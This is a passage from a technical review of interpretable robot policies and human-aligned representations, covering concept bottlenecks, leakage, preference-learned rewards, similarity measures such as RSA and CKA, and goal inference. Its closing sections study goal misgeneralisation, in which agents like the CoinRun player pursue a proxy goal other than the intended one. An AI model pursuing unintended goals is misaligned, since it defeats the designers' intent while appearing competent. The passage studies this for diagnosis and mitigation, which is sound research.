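This design replaces DECSTR's handwritten predicates with learned ones, which saves much human work. Earlier bottleneck models either needed people to label the concepts or scored how well a picture matched a phrase. Wen and colleagues object that a good match doesn't guarantee that the concept is present. But their robot still learns to use "open" as GPT-5.1 does, which may differ from how its owner uses it, and it can't act on a concept that the language model left off the list. The tree also uses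 human terms only to choose a skill. A separate policy moves the arm, and the tree doesn't explain how the arm grips the door.

When the robot makes a mistake, a person can tell whether it misperceived the scene or drew the wrong conclusion. If the score for "door closed" is high while the door is open, she can set it to 0, and the tree gives a new answer without retraining. Wen and colleagues show individual cases in which this fixed a wrong decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests bottleneck models outside robotics, describes another way to correct errors, by editing the image. For example, if a detector misses faint dots on a patch of skin, the user can darken them.

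*LICORICE* (2024) measured how correcting concept values affected simulated agents. In three of its environments, the experimenters corrupted each value with 20% probability, then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful. The agents' rewards rose as more values became correct. In one case, changing only whether a door was open changed the agent's action. These corrections came from a program with access to the true values, whereas a robot's owner would have to notice the error while the robot was moving.

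Correcting one concept can also leave others inconsistent with it. If a user changes "door closed" to "no", the score for "oven running" should probably fall too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) has the model learn which concepts go together, so correcting one also adjusts related ones. This made corrections significantly more effective on synthetic tabular data and on photographs. It is less certain whether such corrections help people who work with agents. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, names studies with people as the most pressing next step.

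### Leakage

A concept score can carry information about things other than the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the coffee robot's only concept is "mug upright", and a laptop is in the way on half its trips. The network could output 0.9 for an upright mug when the desk is clear and 0.8 when there is a laptop. A person would read both scores as "upright", but the part that chooses the action could choose the straight path for scores above 0.85 and the detour for scores below it. The robot's route would then depend on the laptop, even though its list of concepts doesn't include laptops.

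Training can encourage this. Many bottleneck policies, including ConceptTree's concept layer, learn by minimising a sum of two errors:

total error = concept error + λ · action error

ConceptTree's second term measures how well a simple classifier can predict the expert's skill from the concept scores. In the coffee example, the usual penalty for a score *s* when the right answer is "yes" is −ln *s*, which is 0.105 at 0.9 and 0.223 at 0.8. Lowering the score on half of the trips therefore raises the average concept error by only 0.059. Without the leak, the robot can only guess between the straight path and the detour, which gives a skill-prediction error of ln 2, or 0.693. With the leak, that error can fall almost to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total whenever λ is above about 0.085.

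Leakage also makes corrections dangerous. If the owner sees a score of 0.8 for a mug that is plainly upright, she may correct it to 1, and the robot will then take the straight path over her laptop.

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the robot acts on it. Both 0.8 and 0.9 become 1, so the hidden signal disappears. The robot can then no longer avoid the laptop, and the engineer can tell from this that a concept is missing from the list. Rounding doesn't stop every leak, though. If the list also contained "lamp on", which is irrelevant to the task, joint training could lead the network to give the lamp the wrong score whenever it detected a laptop.

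Another remedy is to train the concept scores on their labels alone, freeze them, and only then train the part that chooses the action. Training then no longer rewards leakage, but it can still happen by accident. For instance, the detector might give mugs slightly lower scores on a cluttered desk, and the later stage might learn to use that difference. ConceptTree trains its tree after the concept scores are fixed, but by then the skill term has already influenced them. The tree's thresholds can also fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so leakage is still possible.

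Engineers can also give the policy a few unnamed numbers alongside its concepts. The concept scores are then less likely to encode information beyond the concepts themselves, and the robot loses less performance if the list of concepts is incomplete. However, the policy no longer acts from named concepts alone, and a person can't interpret the unnamed numbers.

### What a bottleneck costs

An incomplete list of concepts should make a robot worse at its task, but there is little good evidence on how much worse. Wen and colleagues found that, overall, ConceptTree completed more of its four tasks than the methods they compared it with, most clearly on the harder tasks. One of those methods was a vision-language model that chose skills directly from the picture and the task description. This shows that a readable policy can compete with an opaque one, but not how much the concept bottleneck hurts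 performance, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Measuring that would require comparing the same network with and without the bottleneck.

*Prism* (2026) compared agents that play the board game Go with and without a bottleneck. With one training method, the two versions performed equally well, within the margin of error. With another, the bottleneck version scored higher, but only because the ordinary version was still making some random moves during the test. Go is an easy case for a camera-free agent because the board is fully visible and the possible moves are fixed.

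The concepts in *Prism* also have numbers instead of names. Concept C16 was active in 15.4% of positions, and when the experimenters replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random ones, the agent's win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for a concept active twice as often lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. A person can therefore find out that C16 matters a great deal without learning what it means. The narrow channel makes an agent's decisions easier to trace, but people can understand them only if they already know the concepts.

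### Learning a representation from people's judgments

Instead of writing the list of features themselves, engineers can try to learn from a person's answers what she attends to. In feature-by-feature teaching, she shows the robot one thing that matters to her at a time. To teach closeness to the laptop, she might guide the arm from just above the keyboard to the far side of the desk, and the robot would learn a number that falls as the arm moves away. She knows what the number stands for because she taught it, but she has to think of every feature herself and demonstrate each one separately.

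In SIRL, a method based on similarity queries that Bobu and others introduced in 2023, a person sees three robot movements and picks the two most alike, without having to name anything. Training then changes the representation so that those two are closer to each other than to the third. If she keeps pairing movements that avoid a laptop, the representation has to encode the laptop in some form. Her answers don't depend on which movement she likes, so the same representation could serve someone with different preferences. However, Tian and colleagues point out that these earlier methods worked from predefined features or simple inputs such as positions, not from camera images.

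### Training a visual encoder on preferences

Tian and colleagues' own method, RAPL (2023), starts with camera pictures and a vision network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects. It retrains only the last layer, which outputs 32 numbers for each picture. The training data are rankings of three videos. If a person prefers video *i* to *j* and *j* to *k*, RAPL takes this to mean that *j* is more like *i* than *k* is. Training looks for the representation φ that makes all these answers as probable as possible:

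maximise over φ: Σ *P*(*j* over *k*)

The sum runs over all the ranked triplets, and *P*(*j* over *k*) is the probability given earlier for triplet choices, which rises as *d*(*i*, *j*) shrinks relative to *d*(*i*, *k*). A method called optimal transport calculates the distance *d* by finding the cheapest way to match the frames of two videos:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = min<sub>μ</sub> Σ<sub>*t*,*t*′</sub> *c*(φ(*o*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*t*</sup>), φ(*o*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*t*′</sup>)) · μ<sub>*t*,*t*′</sub>

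Here *c* is the cost of matching frame *t* of one video to frame *t*′ of the other, and μ is how much of the first frame's weight goes to the second. For example, suppose each video has two frames, each with half the weight, and φ gives one number per frame. The preferred video is (0, 1) and the robot's is (0, 3). Matching the frames in order gives a total cost of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, while swapping them gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the distance is 1.

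The same matching then provides a reward. The worse a frame of the robot's video matches a video of the task done well, the lower its reward, so in the example the first frame earns 0 and the second earns −1. The robot uses the rankings only to learn what to look at. The more common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a network to predict the reward directly from a picture. Tian and colleagues found that it needed far more answers from people.

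The tests of RAPL used simulated versions of cleaning a kitchen counter. In one simple scene, the agent had to push objects to a goal region while avoiding a forbidden zone. In another, it had to push the objects there together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the agents succeeded about 80% and 60% of the time, respectively, roughly as often as agents trained on the true reward. On a more realistic robot arm that had to push objects together, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, while RLHF with the same 150 rankings stayed at about 10% or below. With fewer rankings, RAPL's success on this task fell gradually.

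| Rankings used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

In a further test, the table held objects of several colours and shapes, but only shape mattered. RAPL still reached about 65%, so it had learned to ignore colour.

All of these rankings came from a simulated person, and real people are less consistent. Even with this ideal feedback, RAPL's reward matched the true reward only moderately. Over a video of the robot arm pushing objects together, its average rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59, compared with 0.38 for RLHF's reward.

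### Twenty answers from a real person

In December 2024, Tian, Wu and colleagues extended this work to real rankings and a real robot arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. They first trained a policy for each of three tasks on 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing it, some of them bad. The robot might pick up a cup with a finger inside it, crush a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, or hold a fork by its tines and drop it from too high.

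For each task, the user gave 20 rankings. RAPL learned a reward from them, used it to rank 200 more examples automatically, and adjusted the policy with those rankings. This saved considerable time, because collecting 200 human rankings for a single task had taken about a day. The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table shows the share of arrangements in which the user considered the behaviour good.

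| Task | Original policy | RAPL, 20 rankings | RLHF, 20 rankings | RLHF, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag of chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so the table can't show that RAPL does better on the cup task than 100 human rankings. The improvement over the original policy is much larger and appears in all three tasks. This is good evidence that a robot can learn what a person wants from a few answers, at least in tasks where good and bad are easy to tell apart.

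It is weaker evidence that the robot uses her categories. RAPL's 32 numbers have no names, so she can't check whether one of them stands for "holding the handle". If the robot makes a mistake, she can only respond by ranking more videos.

The RAPL experiments also do not show that the network moving the arm divides up the scene as the person who gave the judgments does. In the simulations, the policy received the exact positions of the robot and the objects, and RAPL's representation only supplied the reward. On the real arm, the policy had its own vision encoder, which learned from the demonstrations. In both cases, the human judgments shaped how training scored the robot's behaviour.

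### When "human-aligned" means matching bodies

RAPL's reward also transferred between makes of robot arm, because much of what the user cared about concerned the objects. Other researchers want representations that transfer from human hands to robots. They often call these human-aligned too, but they mean something different by the term.

Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-VLA*, want to train VLAs on videos of people, which are much cheaper to collect than robot demonstrations. An ordinary vision encoder tends to put videos of people in one region of its representation and videos of robots in another, even when both are doing the same thing. HARP therefore uses pairs of videos that show a person and a robot performing the same task. It leaves the encoder's output for the person's video, *f*<sup>H</sup>, unchanged and adapts the encoder for the robot's video. The main part of the alignment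 error is

max(0, *m* + *d*(*f*<sup>R</sup>, *f*<sup>H</sup>) − *d*(*f*<sup>R0</sup>, *f*<sup>H</sup>))

where *f*<sup>R0</sup> and *f*<sup>R</sup> are the outputs for the robot's video before and after the adaptation. The error reaches zero once the robot's video is closer to the person's than it originally was by a margin *m*. If they started at a distance of 0.5 and *m* were 0.1, they would have to come within 0.4. A second term keeps each robot video closer to its own partner than to other people's videos.

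Given a video from one body, the adapted encoder ranked its partner first among the other body's videos 79% of the time, compared with 44% for the original encoder. Using the adapted encoder also raised the policies' success rate on 18 simulated tasks from 38% to 47%. In real-world tests of picking, pushing, pressing and flipping, the full system averaged 76%, compared with 69% for π0.5, but Zhu and colleagues warn that the systems differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

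But this procedure uses no human judgments of similarity. "Human" refers to the body in the video, and the target *f*<sup>H</sup> is a vision encoder's representation of that body performing a task. The encoder may have learned some human categories from its earlier training on pictures and text, but matching robot videos to its output can't show that it did.

When a person and a robot both reach for a soup can that always stands at the same spot, HARP can align the two videos equally well whether the encoder represents "the soup can" or "whatever is at this spot". The robot would then find the right human video every time, but it might still fetch the cereal if somebody put it where the can used to be.

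## Testing whether an agent groups things as people do

To test whether HARP's encoder groups things as people do, which its success at pairing videos doesn't show, researchers can ask people which things are alike and check whether the same things lie close together in the agent's representation. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues divides this research by aim. Some studies measure how far two representations agree, some bridge them by translating both into a shared space, and some increase their agreement by changing at least one of them. Measuring needs no translation because it compares only the distances within each representation.

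### Four items from a kitchen

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the standard way to measure agreement. It has four steps:

1. Choose the items, for example a full cup, an empty cup, a plate and a laptop.
2. Collect human judgments. A person might rate how different the two items in each pair are, from 0 to 10.
3. Compute the agent's distances. Show the agent a picture of each item, record the activations at one layer, and measure how far apart they are for each pair.
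4. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair once. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the robot computes two numbers for each picture: (0, 0) for each cup, (3, 0) for the plate and (3, 4) for the laptop. Pairs of pictures that are equally far apart share the average of their ranks.

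| Pair | Person's rating | Rank | Robot's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup, empty cup | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty cup, plate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Full cup, plate | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Plate, laptop | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty cup, laptop | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Full cup, laptop | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.97, even though the robot can't tell a full cup from an empty one.

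A second robot represents each object with the same two numbers and a third, which is 6 for the full cup and 0 for everything else. It has all the information the first robot has, and it also records whether a cup is full, which matters most when it tilts one over a keyboard. But its full cup is now further from the empty cup than the plate is from the laptop, and its correlation with the person drops to 0.37. An engineer who chose the robot with the higher score would pick the first one, which would spill the coffee because it doesn't record whether a cup is full. A high overall score can therefore hide a failure to make the most important distinction. The engineer can guard against this by testing many pairs that differ only in that distinction and reporting their results separately.

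The third step also involves a choice of layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that the layer that best matches human behaviour varies widely between networks. In convolutional networks (an older image-processing design), it was always the last layer. In vision transformers (a newer design) trained on captioned pictures, it was in the middle. Researchers often report only the best layer, but a robot may use information from a different layer to move its arm. *MAME* (2026) found that image networks and people agreed well on high-level features of pictures, but its results suggested a mismatch in low-level processing.

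### Odd-one-out triplets

People use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 4. Triplets avoid this problem because people only have to make a choice. In the odd-one-out version, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The agent's odd one out is the item that remains after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Its score is the share of triplets on which it gives the human answer, and guessing would score 33%.

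The four kitchen items form four triplets. The robot that can't see whether a cup is full agrees with the person on all four, and the robot that can see this agrees on only one. So changing the type of question doesn't solve the problem of the hidden distinction.

The largest collection of human answers comes from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. It contains judgments by 12,340 people on 4.7 million triplets, less than half a percent of the billion or so that the 1,854 objects allow. Because the collection has only one picture per object, it can't be used to test whether a model separates full cups from empty ones.

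Language models can answer the same kind of similarity question as people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 of the THINGS objects. They used the answers to build a map of the objects for each model and compared it with the human map. Models trained to follow instructions came closer to people than models without that training, while size made little difference. Studdiford and colleagues used questions instead of activations partly because nobody has a general method for finding the part of a model that carries its knowledge of concepts. But a model that gives human-like answers may still compute them in an unfamiliar way. A VLA that outputs only movements can't answer such questions,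 so engineers have to work from its activations.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a third measure, which researchers use mostly to compare one network with another. It first subtracts the average activations from those for each item. The similarity of two items is then the dot product of their activations, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This gives a table of similarities *K* for one representation and *L* for the other, and

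CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>² · Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub>²)

The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In the coffee errand, suppose again that the person attends to the mug's tilt and how close it is to the laptop. The test uses the four combinations of upright or tilted and far or near. Three robots would score as follows when compared with the person.

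| What the robot encodes | CKA |
|---|---|
| Tilt plus nearness, and tilt minus nearness | 1 |
| Tilt, and ten times nearness | 0.714 |
| Tilt alone | 0.707 |

The first robot scores 1 although neither of its numbers stands for tilt or nearness. Rotating a representation spreads the same information differently over its numbers, but doesn't change its CKA score. Nor does changing the overall scale, such as by doubling every activation. RSA with ordinary distances also ignores rotation and scale, and its rank version ignores how much larger one distance is than another. An odd-one-out test depends only on which pair is closest. Ignoring rotation and scale is sensible, because which activation carries what information is largely an accident of training.

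The other two robots have almost the same score, although one encodes both facts but gives nearness too much weight, and the other encodes nothing about the laptop. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which robot was which.

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) object that measures like CKA give the degree of similarity between two systems without identifying the features they share. They also tested methods that split activations into separate features and align those of two models. A method could translate one model's activations into the other's without matching their individual features, or match the features without translating well. An engineer who needs to know whether a robot encodes "near the laptop" therefore has to look for that concept directly, for instance with a probe.

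### Vision models at three levels of abstraction

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November, is the most extensive recent attempt to measure and then increase agreement with people. The researchers suspected that vision models capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad categories like animals, which include things that look as different as a dog and a fish.

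They began with a large vision model and learned a linear map, plus a constant, that made its similarities fit the human answers in THINGS. The training also accounted for how much people were likely to disagree on each triplet. The resulting "teacher" matched human answers on 61.7% of new THINGS triplets, close to the estimated limit of 66.7% set by human disagreement. They then used the teacher's representation to sort over a million photographs into 500 clusters, drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's response to each. They trained several other vision models to reproduce these responses, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

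For the test they collected new human judgments, called Levels, from 473 participants, according to the study's 2024 preprint. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some required subtle distinctions within a category, and some combined two members of a category with one item from outside it.

| Triplets | Original models | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
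| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from a category, one outsider | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The first row supports the researchers' suspicion. The weakest original model did barely better than guessing on broad distinctions, while some models were excellent at spotting an outsider. A single score for all the triplets would have obscured this difference. One original model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after training it placed them near other animals. The trained models were also more uncertain on triplets that took people longer to answer. On the broad triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time was about 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 before training.

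Some figures in the table exceed the agreement between people. This is possible because the researchers measured that agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others who saw the same triplet. If four out of five people choose the same picture, those four match the majority of the rest and the fifth doesn't, so human agreement is 80%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%. The trained models therefore match the majority more often than a typical person does, and the human figure is a benchmark, not an upper limit.

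### Similarity depends on the context

The models in the *Nature* study give every picture a fixed place, so the similarity between any two pictures never changes. People's judgments vary more with context. A person asked to find the odd one out among a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart might exclude the dog, since the other two are means of transport. But when people could also see a picture of a deer, they excluded the canoe.

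*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) takes this example from an existing set of human judgments. In the original task, participants saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues treated the central picture as the context and asked models to identify the odd one out among the two chosen pictures and one that the participant had not chosen.

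Their method lets the context change the weight of each feature. The similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* is

*s*<sub>ij|c</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> *A*<sub>c</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>

where *x* is a picture's list of numbers and *A*<sub>c</sub> is a matrix that a small network computes from the context picture. In a simple case, *A*<sub>c</sub> just multiplies each feature by a weight. Let the first feature be 1 for a cup and −1 for a bowl, and let the second be 1 for full and −1 for empty. With weights of 2 for the kind of dish and 1 for fullness, the similarity of a full cup and an empty cup is 2 − 1 = 1, and that of the full cup and a full bowl is −2 + 1 = −1. The bowl is the odd one out, which suits somebody putting dishes away. If the weights change places, so do the two similarities, and the empty cup becomes the odd one out. That suits somebody carrying dishes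 past a laptop.

Adding the context raised accuracy by up to 15% over an otherwise identical model that ignored it. Accuracy improved for all six vision models that Born and colleagues tested, including three from the *Nature* study already trained on human judgments.

This weakens the idea that people have a single similarity table for a robot to match. A person's ratings of kitchen items may apply only to the situation she was in, and the robot that scored 0.37 above might score much higher if she rated the items while carrying coffee. For an agent, the most important context is the task. Born and colleagues studied only the influence of another picture, but they list goals among the influences that future models should include. Until such models exist, researchers testing a robot can at least tell participants what the robot is trying to do.

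### Whose categories count

Context explains some disagreement, but people also disagree with one another on the same question. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They assigned each of 1,799 Americans one animal or politician and asked questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering carelessly. But two people picked at random agreed only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

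The researchers then grouped participants whose answers followed the same pattern. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of their meaning. The chance that two people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. Participants were largely unaware of these differences. At most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

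Two people can pick out the same birds as finches and still disagree about whether a finch is more like a chicken or a seal. In a second experiment, participants mostly agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided on whether seals are graceful. An older finding that Marti and colleagues cite may matter more for a robot that fetches things. The linguist William Labov observed that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and that they disagree most about unusual examples. A robot sent for a cup could therefore bring a wide one that its owner considers a bowl, even if most people would call it a cup.

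Disagreement limits how well any fixed set of answers can match everybody, and it makes the average a questionable target. If three housemates answer three triplets and each is in the minority once, the majority's answers match nobody's full set. *Consensus Paper* (2023) argues that using averaged data in research on abstract concepts hides individual differences and assumes that young adults' average responses hold for everyone.

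A robot's purpose should determine whose categories count. A robot in a public building serves strangers, so the majority's categories are a reasonable starting point, provided its makers check how well it works for people who group things differently. A household robot should use the categories of the people who live there. In both cases, testers should report the robot's agreement with each person or group as well as the average.

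### Whether a match helps a robot

The best evidence that a human-like representation is useful comes from image classification. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues gave their models a single labelled example of each category, then tested them on new pictures. Training on the teacher's judgments improved the results in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and in one case, with pictures of pets, accuracy rose 2.7-fold. The trained models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

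This result looks more encouraging than the earlier finding that models with middling alignment need the most data. That finding came from comparing different models, while this one came from comparing each model with its own earlier version, which is a better test of the change. Still, the comparison can't separate the gain due to human judgments from the gain due to the teacher, a large model that also passed on its own knowledge. Naming a pet from one example is also very different from picking up a cup, so the gain may not carry over to embodied agents.

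Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, a study from October 2026, deal with robots directly, but compare their representations with something else. They ask whether situations that are close together in a model's representation call for similar movements. From each recorded episode they take one camera picture and the instruction, and average the model's features for both. They also take the path that the robot's hand followed afterwards, including its angle and grip. For each episode, they then find the *k* nearest neighbours by features and the *k* nearest by movement, usually ten of each. In its basic form, the score is the average overlap:

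score = (1 / *Nk*) Σ |neighbours by features ∩ neighbours by movement|

If four of an episode's ten neighbours appear in both sets, that episode contributes 0.4. The published results use a refined version of this measure, related to centered kernel alignment (CKA). Xie and colleagues compared these scores with how often robots completed their tasks.

| Models | Number | Correlation with task success |
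|---|---|---|
| VLAs, in simulation | 12 | 0.72 |
| Vision-language models, before robot training | 8 | 0.68 |
| World-action models, in simulation | 6 | 0.72 |
| Policies on real robots | 5 | 0.83 |

Task success for the vision-language models is measured on the VLAs later built from them. The vision-language models' scores on tests that ask questions about pictures had almost no correlation with that success (−0.15). This is weak evidence against the idea that models that describe scenes well in human terms will also act well in them.

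Few models were tested. Even for the 12 VLAs, the correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.91, and it accounts for only about half of the variation in success. Xie and colleagues stress that their result is correlational and that they haven't yet shown that training for a higher score improves a robot. In one pair of VLAs that differed only in whether training could change the vision encoder, keeping it fixed lowered the score by 41% and task success by 40%. That fits their view, but fixing the encoder may have harmed the robot in other ways.

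None of this measures whether an agent groups situations as people do. People steered the robots in the VLA recordings, but the score uses only the resulting paths, and nobody judged which situations were alike. Sensorimotor alignment can also conflict with human grouping. Reaching for a cereal box where the soup can used to be takes nearly the same movement as reaching for the can did, so a representation that groups the two may score well on alignment, although a person who wants soup would keep them apart. The path comparison also adjusts for differences in speed, which may be the main difference between carrying a full cup and carrying an empty one.

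Neither study therefore shows that human-like grouping makes a robot better at its work. RAPL came closer because rankings of videos improved what robots learned, but those rankings were based on which behaviour was better, not which situations were alike. A direct test would measure how well the representations of several robot policies agree with human judgments for the same task, and compare that agreement with how often each policy succeeds when the cans and cups are no longer in their usual places.

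## Finding an agent's goals and plans, from outside and from inside

Moving objects from their usual places can also show what an agent is aiming for. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

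This failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. An agent that falls into a pit fails differently, because it no longer acts competently towards any goal. CoinRun correctly gave 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, so checking the reward wouldn't have revealed the problem.

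### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

An observer who watched only the training levels could not have determined the agent's goal. Suppose the observer initially considers "get the coin" and "reach the end" equally likely. The agent would behave the same way in every training level under either goal, so by Bayes' rule each stays at 50%, whether the observer watches one level or 100,000. Now suppose the coin is halfway along the level, and the observer expects the agent to run past it with probability 0.1 if its goal is the coin and 0.9 if its goal is the end. Seeing the agent run past the coin once raises the probability of "reach the end" to 90%. Machines that infer people's goals face the same ambiguity, but an engineer can put an agent into almost any situation to tell its possible goals apart.

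"Reach the end" could still describe several goals. The agent might be moving right, or it might be heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured moving right. In a maze game, they trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 clear cases. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the line was the correct choice only because the designer intended it to be.

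An agent's score can be a poor guide to its goal. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran into many coins by accident, so its small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, not from looking for the coin.

It may even be wrong to attribute any goal to the agent. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a run: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of "devices", policies that needn't be optimising anything. They call behaviour goal-directed if the agents predict it better than the devices do. They calculated the behaviour's probability under each mixture only in a small grid world. For the video games, they showed only that a plausible goal fitted what the agent did.

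More varied training often helps. Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When the cheese appeared only in a region near the upper right corner, the agent kept using that location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

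Engineers can also automate the choice of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that runs past coins, those include levels where the coin isn't at the end. The method reduced misgeneralisation, but it can only use situations the level generator can produce.

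Sometimes the policy itself is readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. A person could see from the tree that it had learned a route for that layout rather than the general task.

### Scoring goals that people propose

A neural network offers no such tree, so an observer without access to its internals has to summarise its behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, propose a way to test people's guesses about an agent's goals against such a summary:

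1. The observer chooses a few descriptions of the scene, such as what the robot is holding and where it is. These turn each moment into one of a limited number of states.
2. A program counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, and which state follows. The states and the transitions between them form the policy graph.
3. The observer proposes goals, which the method calls desires. Each consists of an action and the states in which it counts, such as letting go of the mug when it is next to the person.
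4. For every state, the program computes the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil each desire. This probability is the agent's "intention" in that state.

For a desire *d* with the action *a*<sub>d</sub>, the intention in state *s* is

*I*<sub>d</sub>(*s*) = Σ *P*(path from *s*) · *P*(*a*<sub>d</sub> | last state of the path)

where the sum covers every path to a state in which the action would count. Suppose a robot holding the mug at the near side of the desk crosses to the far side in 80% of cases and otherwise gives up. At the far side, it puts the mug down next to the person in 75% of cases and otherwise gives up too. Its intention to deliver the coffee is 0.75 at the far side and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 at the near side.

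The observer also sets a threshold below which the method attributes no intention. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but explains less of the robot's behaviour. If the robot spends 30% of its time at the near side and 20% at the far side, the method explains half of its time with a threshold of 0.5, and the attributed intention comes true in 66% of cases on average. With a threshold of 0.7, the intention comes true in 75% of cases, but the method explains only 20% of the robot's time.

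*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, and builds each graph from 1,500 episodes. In one cramped kitchen, the graphs show that one agent in a pair only cooks while the other only serves.

The method also revealed a less obvious habit. An agent from another pair stood in front of finished soup holding a dish, yet its intention to serve was only 0.505, meaning it left the serving to its partner almost half the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trace this to the partner's position near the dishes. The partner often picked one up, and if it couldn't then get any soup, it was stuck with the dish and stopped cooking.

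However, the number measures what is likely to happen, which can differ from what the agent is aiming for. If the graph's only description were "start of a level", the CoinRun agent that got 59% of the moved coins would have an intention of 0.59 to get the coin, and a threshold of 0.5 would attribute to it a goal it almost certainly didn't have. Adding a description such as whether the agent has already passed the coin would expose the mistake, but the observer would have to think of it. The method also can't explain courses of action that the agent never took while the observer was watching. If the soup can were always in the same place, "pick up the soup can" and "pick up whatever is at this spot" would get identical scores.

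### The dispute over measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. Their targets include a definition by MacDermott and others, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

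Their main objection concerns how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or be content to wait. Adding a condition to any goal produces another goal, and the same behaviour will often fit both. An observer could test one of these distinctions by swapping the cheese, but the number of possible distinctions is unlimited.

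Other agents make goal-directedness harder to measure. If a second mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. To decide, the first mouse has to model the second mouse's reasoning about the first, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

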